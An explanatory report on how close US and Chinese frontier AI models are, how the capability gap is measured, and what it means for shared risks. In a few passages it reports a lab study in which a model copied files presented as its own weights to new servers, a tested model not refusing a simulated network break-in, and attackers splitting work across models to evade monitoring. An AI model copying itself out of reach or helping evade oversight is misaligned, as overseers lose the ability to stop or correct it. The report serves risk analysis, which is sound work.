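# How close US and Chinese AI models are, and what that means for risks both countries share

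## What convergence means and why the size of the gap matters

The most capable artificial intelligence models come from companies in the United States and China. These models are general-purpose, so a single one can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. US companies have led for most of the technology's short history, and their lead over Chinese companies once looked comfortable to US policymakers. By 2026, the gap was so small that analysts disagreed about whether it still existed.

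Convergence means that this distance is shrinking. It does not mean that the distance has reached zero, and it can stop or reverse.

Companies and investors watch the gap between US and Chinese models. It affects safety too, because some of the harm that advanced AI could do would cross borders. People who study those harms want to know whether it matters that two rival countries, rather than one, can build the systems that might cause them.

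### Who builds the leading models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the top of the US field as a contest among three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them. China has no such trio. Dozens of Chinese companies maintain their own models, and some of them came to the work from odd places. These are the names that matter most for comparing the two countries:

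| Company | Country | Best-known models | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | AI company |
| OpenAI | US | GPT, ChatGPT | AI company |
| Google | US | Gemini | Internet company |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek R1, V4 | Side project of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Beijing start-up |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Spin-off from Tsinghua University |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud company |
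| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seedance | Owner of TikTok |

The leading Chinese model often comes from a new company. DeepSeek was the early favourite, but attention shifted to Z.ai in June 2026 when it released GLM-5.2. A month later, the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3 sent Z.ai's shares down 40% in two days, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model that June, LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips. So the gap between the US and China does not depend much on how any one Chinese company performs. For the same reason, a promise of restraint from one Chinese company would change little unless Beijing held the others to it.

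### Open-weight and closed models

Developers in the two fields also differ in how openly they release their models, and this difference matters more for safety. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or put them online for anyone to download, which makes it open-weight. People often call open-weight models open source, but the term is loose because most developers do not publish the training code and data.

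*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, explains the consequences of keeping a model closed or releasing its weights. Every request to a closed model passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can screen and log requests and fix a flaw for all users at once. With an open-weight model, the user holds a private copy. Nobody else sees what the user does with it, further training can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall it. Open weights also let outside researchers inspect the model, let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give poorer countries the use of a technology that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

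According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, while the strongest US models are closed. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too, but not their best ones. Much of the difference is commercial. US companies earn their money from subscriptions and metered access. Chinese companies have less computing power, partly because US export controls keep the most advanced chips from them. Releasing a model openly helps them because outside developers test and improve it, as the technology specialist Alvin Graylin argued in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds a political argument in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which presents the closed approach as a way for a few companies and nations to monopolise the benefits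 of AI.

When a leading Chinese lab reaches a given level of ability, it usually makes that ability available to anyone with the hardware to run the model, whatever its motive for doing so.

### The basic terms

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a Chinese-led group of experts with foreign co-authors, defines it by what systems can do, with no fixed threshold for size or training cost, so the boundary moves as models improve. In late July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above every other public model, so those two marked the released frontier. The unreleased frontier also includes any models that companies keep internal.

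The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the best US and the best Chinese model at one date. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' testing bodies, tested models on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached step 28.5.

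Lag is the same gap measured in time. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 came out in June 2026 and, according to Fortune, performed at the level of OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, a lag of about four months.

Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. For example, a criminal might tell a model to break into a company's network. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and monitoring accounts. When the testers told Kimi K3 to break into a simulated company network, its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

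Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users in ways people cannot stop or correct. It can happen without criminal intent and can begin inside a well-meaning company. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied files to new servers after researchers presented the files as its own weights. The same act outside the laboratory would be loss of control if nobody could find or shut down the copies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some call it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

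Chinese institutions use much the same vocabulary. The World Internet Conference group, which does not speak for any government, included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Renmin University as well as Cambridge. It counts both loss of control over highly autonomous systems and the spread of dangerous capabilities among its "catastrophic and existential risks".

### What "China has caught up" can mean

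When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the US had lost its advantage in advanced AI. Such a claim can be true in one sense and false in two others.

In its weakest sense, convergence means that Chinese models match US ones on some tests, which they plainly do. Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. On the 35 benchmarks (standard tests) that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, chose and published, the model outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Which country is ahead therefore depends on which tests one picks.

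Even a fair test can mislead about the trend. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the US-China gap can shrink on one metric while growing on a closely related one. Suppose the leader's model gets 90% of single steps right and the follower's gets 80%, and a year later they get 95% and 90%. The gap has halved, from ten points to five. But on tasks that take 20 steps in a row, where one error ruins the task, the leader would finish 12% in the first year and the follower 1%. A year later they would finish 36% and 12%, so the gap would more than double, from 11 points to 24. Both metrics are valid, and which one to prefer depends on whether the work that matters comes in single steps or long chains.

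A stronger reading of "caught up" is that the best released models are equally capable across the whole range of things people want from them. Good test scores are evidence for this but do not settle it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because Moonshot reported scores at maximum effort, which typically meant far more computation than its US rivals used on similar tests. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, gave DW another reason for caution. Some Chinese labs have used distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which she compared to schools teaching pupils to pass the exam. But she credited most of Kimi K3's success to Moonshot's own talent and resources. Estimates of the overall lag in 2026 range from weeks to nine months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute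 put it at "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap*, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as an upper bound.

In the strongest sense, convergence means that the two countries match in everything they have, including unreleased models and the computing power to run models at scale. When Kimi K3 came close to the best released models in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building their next systems, GPT 6 and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so public benchmarks don't cover this part of the comparison. Computing power is easier to observe, and it matters because a country with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, whether for research, defending networks or attacking them. In *Competing AI strategies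 for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) put Alibaba's planned AI investment at over $53 billion across three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest US cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On these figures, China was not close to catching up in the strongest sense.

Which meaning of convergence matters depends on the danger. What a criminal can do depends on released models, especially those with open weights, and hardly at all on how many chips a country owns. An accident with a very capable system would more likely start with an unreleased model and a lot of computing power. How frightened a government is depends on which version of the convergence claim its officials believe.

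### What a small gap changes

If the gap in general ability really is small, does a second country at the same level add to the dangers both face? And does it make the two governments more or less willing to limit those dangers?

There are good reasons to think convergence adds to the risks. A second set of developers means more places where something can go wrong, and if those developers publish their weights, abilities that US companies monitor become available without monitoring. According to Chan, a sophisticated attacker can split a project between US and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. He also notes that government testers have found Chinese models easier to jailbreak than US ones.

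The opposing argument is that the first country to build a dangerous model has already created most of the risk. If US models can do something dangerous, and people can get access to that ability by tricking the models or stealing them, then a Chinese model that can do the same a few months later adds only a little risk. Specialists use the term marginal risk for how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn, though, that many small additions can sum to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

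The effect on willingness is harder to work out, because the lag also gives the leader time to spare. A company nine months ahead can hold a model back for six months of safety testing and still be first, but a company three weeks ahead would lose its lead. Axios described the US government's version of this problem in July 2026: tougher safety rules could slow US labs just as China speeds up, while looser rules raise the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities. Both countries will rush if they both reason this way.

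But a small gap also undermines the hope that one country could get far enough ahead to deal with the danger alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three ways a race could end badly: a rival could overtake, the competition could set off a war, or humanity could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than people. Losing control would harm everyone, including the winner. When the rival is only weeks behind, even a perfectly cautious country still has to worry about the rival's systems, and it can influence those only by engaging with the rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, likewise warns that racing may run against countries' shared interests if it means cutting corners on risk management.

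The closeness of US and Chinese models gives both countries a reason to make an agreement, but it also makes the agreement harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing but continue safety research. The large shared stake and the small number of leading powers favour such a pause, but it becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month shortens the time a country that cheated would need to reach the frozen frontier. If the rivals start at the same level, there is even less time to respond. Shorter warning requires closer monitoring, and at some point the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to either side.

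Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about how large the gap should be. It supports engaging China on safety, and argues that this is most likely to succeed if the United States and its allies keep a clear lead. The company has a commercial interest in that lead, but whether its argument is right depends on what the leader does with the extra months and how the follower reacts to being held back. Rendall and colleagues expect the follower to react badly. They think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that an open US drive to get there first could provoke the race it is meant to win.

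## How the gap is measured

Every estimate of the gap starts with models answering questions or carrying out tasks. Evaluators then combine thousands of results into one score per model and, to express the gap in months, convert the difference between two scores into time. Each step involves choices, and different defensible choices produce very different estimates. Estimates for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, range from about five weeks to eleven months behind the United States.

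### Human preference votes

Arena, a public website, lets people compare models directly. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. From these votes Arena works out a rating for every model, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. The formula comes from chess:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

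Here d is A's rating minus B's. Two models with the same rating split the votes evenly, and a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

The best-known claim that the gap has closed rests on these ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, puts the US lead in March 2026 at 2.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's rating.

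That percentage isn't meaningful, because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all of Arena's predictions unchanged but cut the US lead to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. A meaningful measure is how often people prefer the US model, which the formula puts at about 56% of the time for a 39-point lead.

Voters found the two models hard to tell apart on the requests that Arena's users type. If both models handle a request well, the vote is close to a coin toss, even if the models would differ widely on a harder one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) classifies such ratings as a measure of perceived usefulness across a changing mix of requests.

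Developers can also tune models to win votes. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies could privately test several variants on Arena, and that extra Arena-style data improves performance on tests derived from Arena. Critics accused Meta of something similar with Llama 4, which Meta disputed. Companies in both countries have the same incentive, so it isn't clear whether tuning makes the measured gap larger or smaller.

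### Weighted averages of tests

Testers can compare models without voters by setting tasks whose answers they can check. Artificial Analysis gives each model a set of such tests and adds the weighted results into an index from 0 to 100. Anyone who dislikes the weights can recalculate the index with different ones, which is an advantage over the more elaborate methods.

The index still depends on someone's choice of weights. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total weight, and concluded that the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Kimi K3 ranked third on it.

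An average also doesn't account for difficulty. Going from 20% to 21% on a test counts as much as going from 98% to 99%, although the second halves the model's errors. Near the top of the scale the leader has little room left to improve, so a follower can narrow the gap in scores while the difference in ability stays the same. One remedy is to compare odds instead of percentages. When scaling01 used Artificial Analysis scores to predict a different index that has no ceiling, switching to odds cut the average error by 37%.

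### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, jointly estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions. CAISI (2026) used a version of it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It starts with a grid of results, one row per model and one column per task. It assumes that each model has a single ability, θ, that each task has a single difficulty, δ, and that

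chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. Its chance of success approaches 100% as θ rises above δ and zero as θ falls below it. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. Nobody has to say in advance which tasks are hard, because a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ. Because the fit accounts for difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took different sets of tests.

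The raw ability scores are small, unfamiliar numbers, so CAISI rescales them to resemble chess ratings. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, explains that 400 points on this scale equal a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance of success is 1 to 1 and a 90% chance is 9 to 1.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so on any given task GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of success. (CAISI's error margins, 28 points on each score, allow anything from about 11 to 18.) Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, at odds of 1 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are 1 to 14, which is a success rate of about 7%. The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives:

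| GPT-5.5 solves the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of the time | 88% | 11 points |
| 90% | 39% | 51 points |
| 50% | 7% | 43 points |
| 10% | 1% | 9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but little of it shows in scores on very easy or very hard tasks. Both models scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics competition. This is weak evidence that they are equally good at mathematics, because the test was too easy to show a difference.

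The 14-to-1 figure applies to single tasks, and the ratio is smaller across a whole test. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were between 4 and 5 times DeepSeek's. A test includes some tasks that are easy for both models and others that neither can do, which makes their average scores closer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the same idea for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but works from each model's overall score on a test instead of its results on single tasks. Each test has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A steep slope means the test separates similar models well. CAISI uses a simpler formula without a slope, which amounts to assuming that all tasks separate models equally well. Epoch AI sets the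 scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As on Arena, percentage differences between scores are meaningless, so Kimi K3's score of 157.3 does not make it "3% behind" Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5.

Both methods reduce a model's abilities to one number. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics but far behind at abstract puzzles, and a single score describes neither result. The forum post *General capability* argues that such a score captures only a "propensity to get high scores across benchmarks". People also design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, so the benchmarks partly depend on the models they are supposed to measure.

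Item response theory may also be less reliable for AI models than for exams. Exam boards have many students and relatively few questions, while AI testers have few models and a great many questions, and the models often cluster at similar levels. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 such situations with data modelled on six real benchmarks. Traditional estimation tools sometimes could not handle the amount of data, and faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when the models were few or unevenly spread. CAISI's DeepSeek chart uses 35 models. Its formula has fewer quantities to estimate than more complex versions, which should help, but small differences between neighbouring models are not very reliable.

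Estimates are also less certain when they rest on few tasks. UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on their scale of hacking ability using only one test, with 41 tasks, so they gave it a wider margin of error than any other model.

The US evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This well-known measure is of little use for comparing US and Chinese models. Costa's audit of the public record up to August 2026 included 35 open-weight models, the kind most Chinese labs release, and found no METR figure for any of them.

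### From scores to months

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the ability that the follower has today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the ability that the leader has today. News reports nearly always use the backward-looking lag, which can be calculated from past data alone, while the forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

To find the backward-looking lag, an analyst looks for the date when a US model first matched the Chinese model's score. Exact matches are rare because companies release models weeks or months apart. The simplest solution is to use the US models that scored just below and just above the Chinese one. In scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, had an ECI score above that of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The US frontier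 therefore reached Kimi K3's level between 4.4 and 5.3 months before Moonshot announced the model.

That calculation used a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI has since raised it to 157.3, which still places Kimi K3 between the same two models. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the spacing of the US releases and leaves out the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of the interval, the model would be more than seven months behind, and at the top it could be less than three months behind.

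The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 used this method and got a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on which country happened to release a model last, and they show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But they depend on the type of curve the analyst fits, and they smooth over sudden jumps. A trend line will be slow to show faster Chinese progress if Kimi K3 is the start of it, while comparing K3 with neighbouring models will understate the gap if K3 is a one-off.

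Converting a gap in points into months also requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI's trend for the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Extended to 16 July 2026, the trend reaches 163.4, six points above Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that gap is about five months. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so the same gap would have been a full year. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the gap in points stays the same. Mowshowitz makes the same observation about Kimi K3, writing that the lag is fewer months than it used to be, "but the months are denser now", meaning that each month brings more progress.

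To measure the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that launched in limited release on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's own trend line is steeper and reaches that score in late December 2026, after 8.6 months. The forward-looking and backward-looking lags would be equal if both countries improved at the same speed, but the Chinese line is flatter, so China takes longer to cover the distance than the United States did.

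The table puts these results next to the ones scaling01 got from the Artificial Analysis index.

| Kimi K3's lag | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward, Moonshot's trend | – | 8.6 months |
| Forward, Chinese trend | – | 11 months |

Switching from one index to the other more than triples the measured lag between neighbouring models, even for the same Chinese model in the same week. The ECI figures are the better guide to general ability because the index accounts for difficulty and depends less on two kinds of task. The forward-looking figures are much less reliable. Anthropic never published an ECI score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from the company's in-house version of the index, and the 90% band around the 11-month estimate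 runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months.

All of these figures are based on launch dates, which come after a company first has the model. Anthropic's staff were already using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would increase the 11-month gap to more than 12 months. Counting both sides from the end of training would be fairer, but companies rarely publish that date.

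### What can change a score

Costa describes a score as the joint result of the model, the test and its version, how the tester prompts the model, the computing budget, the judge who marks the answers, and the date. Even if the model stays the same, a change in any of the other factors can change its score.

Contamination is the most familiar problem. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, and if that text includes the questions from a public test, a model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks. CAISI used two: a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, and PortBench, its own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another language.

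DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on these than on well-known public tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, it scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5, while on PortBench it scored 44% against 78%. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, dropped by almost the same amount, from 73% on the public test to 41% on PortBench. Unless both models had seen the public questions, contamination is a less likely explanation than PortBench being harder, since a harder test can show differences in ability that an easier one misses.

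Public tests also contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI reports rates from 2% to 42% across nine widely used benchmarks. It labels these figures "Precision@50", which usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. The rate for a whole test is therefore probably far lower. Even so, wrong answers in a test's key limit how high good models can score and narrow the differences between their scores.

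A developer can report every score correctly and still make its model look stronger by leaving out the areas where it is weak. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 12 were for vision, 12 for agent tasks, 8 for coding and 3 for knowledge and reasoning. According to scaling01, the list had nothing on hacking, biology or chemistry and no serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own hard mathematics test, FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

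A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write while working on a task, counted in tokens, which are often parts of words. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at UK AISI and two universities, reports tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models with between ten and a thousand times the usual budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the budget rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores rose substantially on several tests, and newer models usually reached higher levels at the large budgets, so a single fixed budget can underestimate the newest models most.

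It is hard to tell whether a small token budget favours US or Chinese models. Giving every model the same smaller budget would probably lower Kimi K3's scores, because they were obtained at maximum effort. But if the strongest models are also the best at using extra tokens, a small budget hides part of the US lead. McFadyen and colleagues tested no Chinese models, so their results can't settle the question. The fairest remedy is to report performance over a range of budgets, as they propose.

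A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, run commands and work through many steps. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold, with fixed budgets. That makes the comparison even, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that developers train their models to work in richer coding tools such as Claude Code, so a basic scaffold understates what they can do. They note that tests with basic scaffolds suggest models can't yet move a whole application to another programming language, although models had already done this for the Bun software project, changing a million lines. They want testers to run each model in its preferred tools. This would show more of what models can do, but a difference in scores could then come from either the tools or the model.

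### The dispute over CAISI's tests

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months, and it read DeepSeek's own figures as implying a gap of about two months. That contrast is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because its technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

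Critics pointed out that CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in a large American lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady one. Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

Brand and Lambert made a more specific complaint, that three of CAISI's nine tests account for most of the result: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and a hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest with its statistical model. The published scores support the complaint. GPT-5.5 averages 87% across all nine tests and DeepSeek 72%, but without those three, the averages are 92% and 88%. CAISI's weighting adds to the effect because it counts its five subject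 areas equally, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, have only one test each. As a result, the three tests carry half the weight among the nine published tests.

Removing these three tests would be a mistake, though, because they are also the ones on which GPT-5.5 had the most room left to improve. Tests that the best models have nearly mastered can't show how far ahead those models are.

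CAISI says in its defence that it fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them by result. It also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, and reproduced the developer's score, to show that it had set the model up correctly. Fixing the list rules out dropping tests that Chinese models happen to win, but a tester could still choose a list on which it expects them to do badly. Reproducing the score gives some support to CAISI's claim about its setup, but GPQA-Diamond consists of questions and answers, so the match is weak evidence that CAISI's scaffold got the best out of DeepSeek on long tasks.

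Epoch AI's index, which is built without PortBench, offers a better check because it rates the same models independently. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 there, just under GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. For this model, then, the independent estimate of the gap is no smaller than CAISI's. But the estimate changes with the choice of model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores 151.0 in the same index, which puts it five to six and a half months behind. CAISI used DeepSeek V4 Pro to represent China because it was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. The two Chinese models' scores overlap within their margins of error, but part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and the lower estimates may come from this choice rather than from any bias in the tests.

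CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.2 about seven to eight months behind, so the US government's testers estimated a slightly smaller gap than Epoch's independent index.

The secrecy of PortBench is harder to fix. If CAISI published the tasks, outsiders could check the results, but developers could also train on them, and the test would lose its value. A second tester with access to the tasks could check the results while keeping the tasks private. UK AISI filled that role when it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July, but only for hacking, and it too belongs to a US ally.

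## What the measurements show, from 2023 to late 2026

In 2023 the best US models were clearly better than the best Chinese ones, even at casual conversation. By 2026 users could hardly tell them apart on everyday requests. On harder work the Chinese models still trailed, by four to eight months in most estimates. That lag grew in the second half of 2025, then shrank in the first half of 2026.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

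The longest-running comparison is the Arena series that Stanford HAI follows. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and China's best model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer about 85% of the time. By March 2026 the lead was down to 39 points, which means people prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time.

Nearly all of that change came in the first two years. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and by February the best US and Chinese models were close to level in the Arena series. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), citing the Stanford survey, reports that the two countries have swapped places at the top of rankings several times since then.

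R1 rattled stock markets and made Chinese models popular abroad. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1 was much better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. In CAISI's tests, it scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, though OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. But R1 solved only 25% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 63% for GPT-5.

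People also tend to exaggerate how far behind China was before R1. The largest lag in Epoch AI's index, which starts in 2023, is 14 months. But Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had trailed by two to three years before DeepSeek and by two to three months since, and DW wrote that China had once been up to five years behind. China probably seemed to catch up suddenly in January 2025 partly because observers noticed models they had ignored.

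### A lag that grew and then shrank

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, US companies developed every record-setting model on its index, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. In a second analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open-weight models in that period were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so this is also close to a US-China comparison.

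The four-month estimate looks low, so the lag may not have fallen that far from the earlier seven months. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A simpler check is to take each leading Chinese model and find the first US model with a higher score. The table shows the results, using Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 and its later scores for July.

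| Chinese model | Released | Score | Best public US model at the time | Gap in points | Months since a US model first scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | Grok 4 (147.4) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6.0 | 5.7 |
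| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 | 4.4 |

For early 2026 this gives five to six months, so four months is best treated as the low end.

The table also shows that China was closer to the US in July 2025 than in July 2026, when commentators said the US lead was gone. In the four months after July 2025, Chinese scores barely changed while OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag more than doubled. It has shrunk since December 2025.

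None of these rows is precise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the Qwen model runs from 142 to 153, so the gap in July 2025 could have been much larger, and the scores change by about a point whenever Epoch AI recalculates them. The gap in the Qwen row is even shorter than the four-month minimum that Epoch AI reports with its own method. The rise to about seven months at the end of 2025 is easier to trust, because three Chinese companies released strong models that autumn and none scored much higher than Qwen.

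UK AISI's estimates also suggest a shorter lag in 2026. According to NDTV, it estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

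### CAISI's four evaluations

The US government has tested the leading Chinese models since 2025. Its results show more about where the gap lies than a single index does.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. On MMLU-Pro, V3.1 scored 89.0%, less than a point below GPT-5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in NIST's announcement that the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which was true of software work but not of MMLU-Pro.

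The announcement also said that a US model could match DeepSeek's performance for 35% less. But in April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US equivalent, on five of seven tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025, three months after GPT-5. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. How far behind it was depended on the task:

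- On SMT 2025, a set of school competition mathematics, it beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92%.
- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 84% against GPT-5's 87%.
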